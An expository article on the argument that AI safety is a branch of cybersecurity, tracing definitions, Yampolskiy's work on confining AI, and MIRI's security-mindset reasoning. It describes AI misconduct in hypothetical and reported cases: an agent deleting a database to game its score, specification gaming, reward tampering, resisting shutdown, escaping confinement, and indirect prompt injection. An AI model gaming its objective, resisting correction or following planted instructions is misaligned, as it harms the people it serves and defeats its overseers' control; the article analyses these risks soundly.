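# Arguments that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity

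## What safety, security and alignment mean, and three forms of the claim

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing aims of their own. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from unauthorized access, change or disruption. Since the early 2010s some researchers, and later some governments, have argued that AI safety belongs with cybersecurity because the risks of AI are security risks, or at least because cybersecurity specialists have the right habits, tools and institutions for dealing with them. By 2019 the argument included the strong claim that AI safety is an extreme subset of cybersecurity. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

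Part of the dispute is about words, and an example helps to keep them apart. A company runs an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as write. One morning the agent deletes the customer database. There are four possible explanations:

- An outsider planted an instruction to delete it in an email that the agent read.
- An employee asked the agent to delete it.
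- The agent misread its task, which was to clear out an old test copy.
- Deletion raised the agent's score. The company rated the agent on how few faulty records remained, and an empty database has none.

The records are gone in every case, but the cause of the loss and the choice of definitions determine whether the company has had a security breach, a safety failure or both.

### Safety and security before AI

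*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) surveyed the traditions that had developed around computer systems whose failure can do serious damage. Safety engineers start from the mishap, an unplanned event that causes death, injury, loss of property or environmental harm. They reason backwards to the hazards, the conditions that could lead to the mishap, and try to design the system to avoid them. For example, an air traffic control system cannot keep pilots alert, so its designers focus on preventing planes from coming too close to each other, a hazard they can control.

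Safety in this sense differs from reliability. Engineers judge reliability against a specification, a statement of what a system is supposed to do. Rushby pointed out that a system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its specification is wrong. The agent that emptied the database to improve its score was unsafe in this way, because it did well on what the company measured.

Security grew out of a different worry, mainly that unauthorized people would learn secrets. Protecting information from improper change and keeping systems available to their rightful users were secondary goals. Specialists now call the three goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a company's customer records, confidentiality fails when somebody copies them without the right to see them, integrity fails when somebody alters them without authority, and availability fails when the company's own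 staff cannot get at them. Deleting the records violates integrity and availability but not confidentiality.

To pursue these goals, security engineers write a security policy, which sets out what a system must and must not allow, and build mechanisms to enforce it. An influential early policy, the Bell and La Padula model for classified information, has two main rules. A program may read only data at or below its own level, and it may write only to data at or above that level, so that a program working for a highly cleared user cannot leak secrets to lower levels. Rushby also described policies under which two people must independently authorize a critical operation.

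Policies and mechanisms are hard to judge without a threat model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a threat model as an account of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objectives. For the customer database, it might include an outsider who wants to disrupt the company's business and can send it email but cannot log in to its systems.

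Most engineers take that attacker to be the difference between the two fields. Mühlberg writes in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) that the fundamental distinction is whether there is an intelligent and malicious adversary. Designers can mostly anticipate the limits of environmental conditions and human error, but an adversary looks for whatever they left out. This affects how people can measure risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) observes in its 2022 glossary that safety specialists often calculate risk from the frequency of random events. In security, likelihoods usually depend on human decisions, and people can seldom put a number on them. Paul noted in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (2015) that safety engineering traditionally left out malevolent behaviour altogether, until attacks such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium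 centrifuges, changed that.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese engineers, whose word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, instead distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety requires that systems not harm their environment, and security requires that threats in the environment not harm the system. A hacked car that hits a pedestrian fails both requirements. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications industries and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The IAEA sees no exact distinction between the general terms. It uses security for intentional acts and safety for the broader issue of harm from radiation, "whatever the cause". On that wording, security looks more like a part of safety than the other way round.

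### The boundary that Lin and colleagues draw for AI

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, applied the test of intent to AI. They define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its ability to remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. On this account, a security problem has an asset worth protecting, an adversary who means to do harm, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

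They illustrate the difference with a communication channel. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives *m′*, which may differ from *m*, and checks whether CRC(*m′*) = *S*. If noise has flipped a few bits, the check will almost certainly fail. But an adversary, Eve, can substitute her own message, compute its checksum by the same rule and send both, and Bob's check will pass. To detect Eve's forgery, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only they hold. Without *k*, Eve cannot produce a valid code for a forged message.

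Bob ends up with a wrong message in both cases, but the tool that deals with noise is useless against Eve. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two fields need separate sets of tools. However, an authentication code, which is meant to detect Eve's tampering, also detects accidental corruption, because a garbled message will not match its code. Unlike an error-correcting code, it cannot repair the message. A defence built for an adversary may therefore also protect against many ordinary failures, which is one reason security methods appeal to people whose main worry is not attackers.

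A second analogy, with a building, shows how the fields depend on each other. Safety corresponds to sound foundations and working sprinklers, and security to locks and badges. A bank vault on a bad foundation is useless, and so is a sprinkler system that an intruder can switch off. Similarly, an attacker who gets past a chatbot's restrictions can make its safety training worthless. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers to manage both kinds of risk together, as Qi and co-authors urged in 2024, but to keep the terms "safety" and "security" distinct.

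Misuse, the harm that people do by using an AI system for bad ends, is the hardest to classify. Lin and colleagues use the word more loosely and split it by intent. They treat it as a safety matter when a user relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice caused by gaps in its training data, and as a security matter when an attacker tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code. Rescorla follows a similar convention, assigning non-malicious input to safety and malicious input to security, but he calls the line blurry. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to push with input that looks much like an attacker's, such as telling the model they will lose their job if it does not help.

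Many authors treat misuse as part of AI safety. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts malicious use among the risks that AI safety should address. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and argue that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, whether the harm is biased decisions, surveillance or a catastrophe. They oppose the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Their definition also conflicts with making it a branch of cybersecurity, since much of the harm it covers involves no security breach. Lin and colleagues worry that using a single word for accidents and attacks, as so wide a definition does, makes it harder to see which remedy fits which risk.

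Alignment is narrower than safety. It means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Lin and colleagues place it on the safety side of their boundary. The agent's deletion of records for a better score was a small alignment failure of the kind researchers call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. This example fits the channel analogy badly. There is no Eve, because nobody meant any harm, but the deletion was not random noise either, because the agent can be expected to do it again wherever the same score rewards it.

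### Which deletions a security team would recognize

The planted instruction is easy to classify as a security problem. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, without communicating with the agent directly. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The case involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and any security team would treat the deletion as its responsibility.

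Whether the employee's request is a security problem depends on the employee's authority and intent. An employee who had no authority to delete the database has broken the company's security policy. One who had the authority and used it out of spite is a malicious insider, a threat that threat models commonly include. If an authorized employee simply named the wrong database, the agent followed its instructions and the policy allowed the action, so the failure is a human error of the kind that safety engineers study.

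The misread task involves no adversary, so it falls outside security by the test of intent. For this reason, Rescorla classifies as a safety problem a real incident in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. The company's security team might still restore the backup and ask why the agent had permission to delete anything, but it would be responding to an accident.

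The definitions differ on deletion for a better score. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the sources of safety risk. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treated them as a security concern in January 2026, when it asked the public for evidence on the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers three groups of risk: adversarial attacks, such as prompt injection and the poisoning of training data; models with a deliberately placed backdoor; and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. The third group includes models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives, and its wording is broad enough to cover the misread task too.

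NIST's third group depends on what the company lost, whereas Lin and colleagues ask whether anyone intended the loss. All four deletions are security problems by NIST's test because the company lost data. If the agent had given a customer bad medical advice, someone might be seriously ill, but this would not be a security problem by that test because the records would still be secret, correct and available. One could define "integrity" broadly enough to cover the quality of advice, but then the term would no longer separate security breaches from other software faults.

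### Three forms of the claim

People who call AI safety a branch of cybersecurity may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The subset claim is that all AI safety problems are cybersecurity problems. The method claim is that AI safety should adopt the methods and standards of cybersecurity, whether or not it is a branch of that field. The institutional claim is that bodies with a security remit should lead work on AI risk.

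The subset claim is the easiest to refute, because it is universal and a single counterexample defeats it. The misread task is enough under the test of intent, while the test of loss requires a case like the medical advice. Even if every serious harm from AI were an unauthorized change to a computer system, the other two claims would not follow. Existing methods might still fail, since they were developed for software whose behaviour is largely predictable, and AI models are not predictable even to their designers. The agencies that now handle cybersecurity might also know too little about machine learning to take charge.

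Rescorla's position shows that one can hold the method claim without the subset claim. He treats failures without a malicious party as safety issues rather than security issues. But for agents, he recommends assuming that the model itself is "maximally malicious" and limiting the damage it could do. His reasons are that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to prompt injection, and nobody can ensure that users give instructions clear enough to rule out harm. Requiring two people to approve any bulk deletion, for example, would stop a harmful deletion whether it came from a planted instruction, a misread task or the pursuit of a score, and nobody would have to predict the cause. Such limits usually make an agent less useful, because they also restrict the work it can do.

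This has some support among practitioners. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant to AI agents but will need adaptation. The request was about security, so this agreement reveals little about problems outside it. A useful method can also belong to more than one field. Safety engineers have long used interlocks, which prevent one event until another has taken place, and requiring approval before deletion is an interlock. Cryptography has also borrowed from safety engineering without becoming a branch of it. Rushby's understanding was that designers of cryptographic devices used the approach of safety engineering, with unauthorized disclosure as the mishap.

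The institutional claim is about who should be in charge, and it can be true for reasons unrelated to the nature of the problem. A government might choose a security body because it has cleared staff, access to secret intelligence and the attention of ministers, and that body could then hire alignment researchers whose methods don't come from cybersecurity. Conversely, a medical regulator could require security controls on hospital AI without involving any security agency. The choice still affects research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a discipline's boundaries influence who works together, which researchers count as experts and who takes part in political discussion, so a body chosen for convenience to lead on AI risk may end up deciding which risks get studied.

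## From safety engineering to an "extreme subset of cybersecurity", 2011–2019

In October 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who founded the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, told a conference in Thessaloniki that research on dangerous machines needed different experts. Most of that research belonged to machine ethics, which tries to build machines capable of moral judgment, and he thought its papers were too philosophical to improve safety. He proposed a new field called AI safety engineering.

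### Why ethical rules would not do

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the published form of the talk, Yampolskiy (2013) complained that researchers mostly argued about which moral code to give machines, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. He argued that no code could satisfy all of humanity, because people disagree about ethics. Some researchers had proposed a Moral Turing Test, which a machine would pass by handling moral questions as people do. He objected that such a machine would sometimes act immorally, as people do. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" and never had to debate right and wrong.

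Yampolskiy explained what he meant by engineering in *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He said that designing an AI system should be like designing a product, where the only concern is liability and the test is whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. A military drone designed this way could find possible targets by itself, but a person would have to decide to fire. The comparison with product design is closer to safety engineering than to computer security, and it is open to Rushby's objection that the specification itself may be wrong.

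In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox expanded the talk into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which gave more attention to machines far more intelligent than people. They criticized rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, the first of which bans injuring human beings. No list of rules can cover every situation, and rules interact in ways that open loopholes. A machine cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could exploit those loopholes. A good score on the Moral Turing Test would not ensure safety either, because a machine can predict what people would call right without being motivated to do it.

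The two versions of the argument differ on law. In the first, Yampolskiy quoted the economist Robin Hanson at length and with approval. Hanson held that people need not care much what robots value, as long as both sides obey laws that protect property and let them trade. Yampolskiy and Fox quoted much of the same passage but rejected it for superhuman machines, because a machine far more powerful than the state could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people offered. Cybersecurity also relies partly on deterrence, since many human attackers fear prison, so this part of its experience would not carry over to such machines.

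Both papers nevertheless treat one task, confinement, as a computer security problem. Confinement means keeping an AI in an environment from which it can exchange information with the outside, through intended or hidden channels, only when its keepers authorize it. Yampolskiy recounts in *The AI containment problem* that Butler Lampson posed the problem in 1973 for ordinary programs that might leak data.

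Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to hold forever. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he claimed only that a more secure environment "might delay" the harm. Yampolskiy and Fox called any such scheme a "stopgap measure" that could be useful until superhuman AI arrived. After that, they wrote, "the AI must want to cooperate". They challenged researchers to build machines that would keep human-friendly values through thousands of generations of redesigning themselves. Ideally, each generation would prove that its next upgrade was safe. One good value would not be enough, because a machine that cared only about happiness might leave people passively receiving an electric current to the brain's pleasure centres.

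They admitted that the proof might be unattainable. A single bug would void the guarantee. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, so an AI might be unable to prove the safety of a successor that reasons as it does. But a machine with a goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, because it is less likely to achieve something it no longer pursues. This helps only if the original goal was right. The paper that set out AI safety engineering in full therefore treated security as the interim measure and what researchers now call alignment as the long-term one.

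By the time of his interview with MIRI, Yampolskiy no longer expected AI to stay safe in the long run. Muehlhauser suggested that engineering constraints might suffice for limited AIs, but that fully autonomous machines would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that constraints would not be enough for fully autonomous machines. But he called every step towards friendly machines impossible, because human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and nobody could verify that an intelligence greater than ours still held them. He added that a clever machine might discard its friendliness as a bias, much as some people brought up to serve God later lose their faith.

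Muehlhauser, a former Christian, accepted the example but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that what counts as rational depends on an agent's goals, so a machine whose ultimate goal was human flourishing would have no reason to regard that goal as a mistake. People's ultimate goals can change because people are not built that way. He did not claim that anybody knew how to build such a machine. The disagreement matters for the role of security because, if good values cannot last, only confinement and similar constraints remain, and Yampolskiy expected them at best to delay the trouble.

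Yampolskiy also applied security terms to problems that arise within an AI system. His 2014 paper, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, covers wireheading, a term from neuroscience for stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. An AI does something similar if it tampers with the measure of its own success and neglects its task. Yampolskiy framed this as a threat to the "integrity" of the reward function and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. This framing identifies the reward function as the asset to protect, but the usual security remedy is to keep unauthorized parties away from the asset, and here the tampering is done by the very system that the reward function is supposed to guide.

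### Security as one area among four

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave security a smaller place. They had drafted the agenda with input from people who attended a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and an open letter based on it collected more than 8,000 signatures. It divides the technical work of making AI robust into four areas:

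- Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity is ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security is preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties.
- Control is keeping meaningful human control over a system after it starts running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

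A verification theorem shows that if a system's environment satisfies the designers' assumptions, its behaviour will satisfy their requirements. A system with such a proof can still do harm, because the assumptions may be false outside the laboratory or the requirements may be wrong. In an example that Russell and colleagues took from his textbook with Peter Norvig, a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No intruder causes the dumping, so even perfect protection against intruders would not stop it. The designers also could not have proved their requirement right, because they had no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

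Security has more in common with verification. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. This also removes bugs that intruders could exploit. Russell and colleagues expected such work to reduce vulnerabilities like Heartbleed, a notorious flaw of the time, but not to eliminate them, because a proof holds only if its assumptions are true.

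Russell and colleagues thought that, for very capable future systems, security researchers would also have to defend against attacks from "within" a system. They wrote that containers for AI might be useful "if the problems of validity and control are not solved", which makes containment a fallback, much as it was for Yampolskiy and Fox. For example, an AI that chooses actions to complete a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it could not finish the task afterwards. They classed this as a control problem and hoped for "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction. A container would only try to stop the AI from acting on its reason to resist, so it would be much less necessary if corrigible design succeeded.

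They were more hopeful than Yampolskiy about defence in general. They could not tell whether AI would make security easier or harder overall, but from a cryptographic perspective, defenders seemed to have the advantage. They did not explain why, but key length is one example. Adding a bit to a secret key takes almost no extra computation and doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try.

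### The standard of zero attacks

In June 2016 Yampolskiy made his case to general readers in *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article in The Conversation. He explained that he was applying cybersecurity techniques to intelligent machines, for instance by containing a dangerous AI much as specialists control self-replicating computer viruses. He considered AI that somebody makes harmful on purpose the most dangerous kind, and he listed militaries, hackers, doomsday cults and AI safety researchers seeking funding among the likely culprits. But he also included poor design and a system's surroundings among the causes of dangerous AI.

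The same year, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) reviewed past AI failures and tried to extrapolate from them in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, the paper that later authors would cite for the subset claim. (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) They credited Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety engineering" in 2010, with "AI safety" as its short form, but noted a use of "safe AI" as early as 1995.

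Their central contrast is that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to "make sure zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms". They put failures of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, on the same level as ordinary security failures, in which somebody loses money, privacy or occasionally a life, and the system's owners can do better next time. AI safety needs the stricter standard because a superintelligence that escaped control might destroy everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

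Stakes this high justify a very strict standard, but they do not make AI safety a security problem. Asteroid defence, for example, is not a branch of cybersecurity, even though a single large asteroid could also end civilization.

The zero standard also makes much of cybersecurity practice inapplicable. Security teams expect some breaches. They watch for intruders, limit how far they can get, restore backups and repair the weakness afterwards, and much of this work assumes that the organization survives its first failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recognized part of this problem. They thought it unwise to beta-test a superintelligence by giving an almost finished version to users and waiting for them to report problems. People could test safeguards by playing the part of the AI, but only up to the level of human ability. Beyond that level, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expected that only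 one test run would ever be possible.

They also assumed, with little argument, that failure would be all or nothing, so that people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or do not. But a machine might first fail in a way that people notice and survive, such as a clumsy attempt to copy itself onto another computer. Detection and repair regain much of their value if such warnings usually come first, but not if a capable machine would behave well until it was sure of winning.

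The case for treating the machine as an adversary rests on a comparison with people. In theoretical computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means showing that a solution to B would also solve A. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker suggested reducing the safety of general AI to what they called the Safe Human Problem, the problem of ensuring that a particular person is safe. Education, law, religion and punishment have never produced people who reliably do not steal, cheat or kill. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker took this as evidence that giving machines the right values would not make them safe.

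As a reduction, this runs in the wrong direction, because it would show that solving the human problem is enough to solve the AI problem, not that it is necessary. Engineers might succeed with a program where parents and judges fail with a person, because they can rewrite the program, or copy it and run it a thousand times under slightly different conditions. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledged that source code is easier to change than DNA but treated the difference as merely practical. The comparison works better as an analogy. People take bribes and put their own interests ahead of those they are supposed to serve, and a machine with its own interests might do the same. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concluded from this that AI safety is "at least partially" an adversarial field, like cryptography. That means AI safety overlaps with cybersecurity, which is a much weaker claim than that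 it is a subset of cybersecurity.

They also argued that safety depends on security in another way, because nobody should consider a safety mechanism functional if a malicious person can defeat it. The sprinklers in Lin and colleagues' building illustrate the same point, although a lock on the valve does not itself put out fires.

The evidence in the 2016 paper mostly concerns failures without attackers, because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker deliberately left out failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts. The paper's timeline has 16 entries, from the General Problem Solver of 1959, which could not solve real-world problems, to a fatal crash of a self-driving car in 2016. The entries include a Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, and a digital assistant that was told "call me an ambulance" and began to address the user as Ambulance. The chatbot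 that became abusive on Twitter in 2016 is a borderline case, because it learned from other users and some of them may have meant to corrupt it. The other entries are evidence that AI can fail without an attacker, which fits poorly with the claim that AI safety is a subset of cybersecurity.

They also saw an exponential trend in the timeline, where ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016. However, the paper dates from 2016 and drew examples from the news and from Yampolskiy's contacts on Facebook and Twitter, so recent events were more likely to be included. Companies were also using more AI by then. Some entries are hardly safety failures, such as a Go program of world-champion standard losing a game.

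### Must every security system fail?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concluded from their timeline that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They also proposed a "Fundamental Theorem" of security, that every security system will eventually fail.

The paper supports its theorem with historical examples instead of a proof. People have picked locks, emptied bank vaults, forged signatures, escaped from maximum-security prisons and broken cryptographic protocols, and the paper claims that every safeguard has eventually failed. But examples of failure are easy to find, while a success, such as a letter that nobody opened, leaves no record. Many safeguards also need to work only for a limited time. The envelope around a sealed bid has done its job if it keeps the bid secret until the auction closes, even if someone could open it a year later. And no amount of success can count against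 the theorem as long as the advice is to wait longer.

Elementary probability gives a better test. Suppose that an attacker makes *n* independent attempts and that each has the same probability *p* of success. The defence withstands one attempt with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, *P* is about 63%, so a defence that stops an average of 999 in every 1,000 attempts will probably fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. For any fixed *p* above zero, *P* approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows. In this respect, the claim that every system eventually fails is sound. A standard close to zero is also demanding. To hold the chance of a breach to 1% over a million attempts, the defender needs a *p* of about one in a hundred million.

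Testing alone could not establish a figure this low. For 95% confidence that *p* is below 10⁻⁸, testers would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure. MIRI (2014) described a related difficulty in safety engineering: autonomous agents must make irreversible decisions with very low failure rates, but they are becoming too complex to test fully.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* never changes, and both assumptions can fail. If a filter always blocks a certain attack, repeating it a million times adds no risk. *p* rises if the attacker learns from each attempt and falls if the defender does. When the risks differ, the chance of surviving all the attempts is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) and so on. If no single attempt is certain to succeed, the chance of surviving an endless series of them is above zero when the sum of the risks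 is finite and zero when the sum is infinite.

Suppose the risk of failure is 0.01 in the first year and halves every year after that. The risks add up to 0.02, and if they are independent, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%, so waiting longer would not make failure certain. A defender could get this pattern by adding one bit to the key each year, if the attacker guesses keys at a steady rate.

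Now suppose the risk shrinks more slowly, from 0.01 in the first year to half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so the system is certain to fail eventually. But the chance of a breach would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, so the system can still be safe enough for any purpose people have.

A superintelligence may well be a harder case. Halving the risk every year, which would bring it to about 10⁻⁸ after twenty years, would be hard, and a machine that kept improving itself could increase the risk instead. Its keepers could learn from failed attempts if they noticed them, but not from a breach that killed them. Yampolskiy may therefore be right to be pessimistic about superintelligence, but that depends on how quickly the machine's abilities grow compared with its keepers' defences, which can't be determined from a general law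 about security systems.

The formula also applies when there is no attacker, so it is as useful to safety engineers as to security specialists. For example, if *n* is the number of miles a self-driving car travels and *p* is the risk of a crash on each mile, the formula gives the chance that the car will crash at least once.

### How a contrast became a subset

In November 2018, Yampolskiy published *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), a journal version of the 2016 paper. He said his purpose was to explain how intelligent systems can fail and how AI safety "is different from cybersecurity". He again wrote that the goal of cybersecurity is fewer successful attacks, while the goal of AI safety is none.

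The following year, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) wrote in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that AI safety "has been defined as an extreme subset of cybersecurity". For the definition, they quoted the 2016 paper's sentence about fewer attacks and zero attacks, but that paper never calls AI safety a subset of cybersecurity. Within about a year, Yampolskiy had used the same sentence both to explain how the two fields differ and to support defining AI safety as part of cybersecurity.

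On a charitable reading, AI safety is an extreme case of cybersecurity because cybersecurity tries to keep attacks from succeeding and AI safety tolerates no successful attacks. This reading works only if every AI safety failure is an attack that gets past a safety mechanism. The robot vacuum cleaner did not get past any safety mechanism when it dumped its dirt on the floor.

Scott and Yampolskiy gave the idea one sentence in a section on definitions and did not build on it. In their introduction, they had written that many of the problems of superintelligence, such as aligning an AI's values with those of humans, look more like international diplomacy than software challenges. They also treated the "Fundamental Theorem" loosely, presenting it as a codified form of the remark that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. The 2016 paper had introduced the two separately, applying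 the remark to ordinary malfunctions and the theorem to security systems.

They took their definition of cybersecurity from Craigen and colleagues, who in 2014 described it as protecting cyberspace, and systems that depend on it, from events that cause actual property rights to differ from legal ones. The definition is unusually broad because it does not mention an attacker. Accidentally deleting a company's records might count as such an event, since the company loses control of data it owns. But bad medical advice interferes with nobody's property, so the subset claim fails even on this definition.

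The cases that they collected point the same way. Scott and Yampolskiy classified failures partly by agency, meaning the degree of human intention behind them. They assigned agency codes to 43 reported failures or groups of failures, which divide as follows:

| Agency | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure | 19 | A robot vacuum cleaner spread dog mess through a house |
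| Negligent | Somebody could, and perhaps should, have foreseen it | 15 | A factory robot crushed a worker |
| Intentional | Somebody caused it deliberately but without malice | 6 | Chinese software blocked mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre |
| Malicious | Somebody meant to do harm | 4 | Hackers made rental scooters display obscene messages |

The numbers add up to 44 because the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 has two codes, accidental and malicious. Scott and Yampolskiy warned that their classification was partly subjective, and they chose the cases as illustrations, so the table does not show how common each kind of failure is. But the cases are enough to test a universal claim, and most of them have no attacker. The Chinese software worked as its operators wanted, but Scott and Yampolskiy counted it as a failure because many western observers would consider the consequences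 harmful.

By then Yampolskiy had also turned to the limits of AI safety. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presented a formal impossibility result for the field. It continued the pessimism of his 2013 interview more than any programme of borrowing tools from cybersecurity.

A few of the failures that Scott and Yampolskiy described are hard to assign to either field. They involve genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep those that score best and vary them to produce the next generation. In one class, graduate students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One project evolved a program that requested moves extremely far away, which won automatically because its opponents' systems crashed when they tried to respond. A security specialist would call this denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to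 its users. But the students had only asked for a program that won, and the algorithm exploited a vulnerability that nobody had been looking for.

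## The argument that a strong optimizer must be treated like an attacker, 2013–2025

The students' tic-tac-toe program crashed its opponents' systems although nobody had set out to attack them. The strongest theoretical argument for the method claim, which writers at MIRI developed from 2013 onwards, generalizes from cases like this. They argued that a system searching hard enough for a high score will find the rare flaws that attackers look for, even if it has no hostile aim, and that its designers should therefore reason about it as security specialists reason about attackers.

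### Asking how a plan will fail

The argument starts from the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail instead of whether it works in ordinary use. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a toy ant farm that came without ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. When he learned of SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

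Schneier recommended the habit well beyond computing. One exercise was to ask whether a person could follow the letter of a law but get around its spirit. An AI system that games its specification follows its designers' instructions in much the same way, although it need not intend to cheat anyone.

Luke Muehlhauser applied the idea to AI in MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013). He complained that people who wrote about safe AI tended to ask how a solution would work instead of how it would fail. His example was a proposal for an AI that could only write text, would be very good at prediction, and would give whatever answer it predicted would achieve the user's stated goal.

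Viliam Bur gave an example of how this could go wrong. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells the user that they will certainly die soon, because it predicts that they will then commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The stated goal did not require the patient to survive. The AI chose a lethal answer because it scored best, even though no outsider had tampered with the AI and it had no ill will toward the user. Muehlhauser added that there was no point in being infinitely sceptical of results that might help, and that researchers still had to think in probabilities.

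### Average inputs and worst inputs

Engineers usually test a system on typical inputs and measure how often it goes wrong. If *L*(*x*) is the loss that input *x* causes, the test estimates the average of *L*(*x*) over the inputs the engineers expect. An attacker chooses *x* to make the loss as large as possible, so a defender has to plan for the maximum loss.

An adversary may find a flaw that random inputs would almost never trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave an extreme example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave and it receives a billion inputs a second. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaw, the program will almost certainly not receive a bad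 one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the program may still find one.

The philanthropist concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer. The professional calls this almost right, but says that what matters is less the adversary than "the optimization part". Something is selecting for unusual outcomes, and it can reach states that the programmer never imagined. From there the argument runs as follows:

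1. Ordinary testing measures average loss over typical inputs, so a flaw that affects very few inputs hardly changes the result.
2. An attacker looks for the worst input, so the rarity of a flaw gives little protection.
3. A system that compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest score is also looking for something rare. If a flaw in the scoring gives some plan an undeservedly high score, the system will tend to choose that plan.
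4. Average results on typical inputs are therefore not enough to show that such a system is safe, even when nobody means any harm.

The agent that emptied a customer database to improve its score can supply the numbers. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans open to it exploits the flaw in its rating by deleting the records. A plan picked at random does so 0.01% of the time, and an engineer who tries 1,000 random plans has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletion at all. But suppose that the agent draws *n* plans independently and compares them. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of them deletes the records is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

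| Plans compared | Chance that at least one deletes the records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

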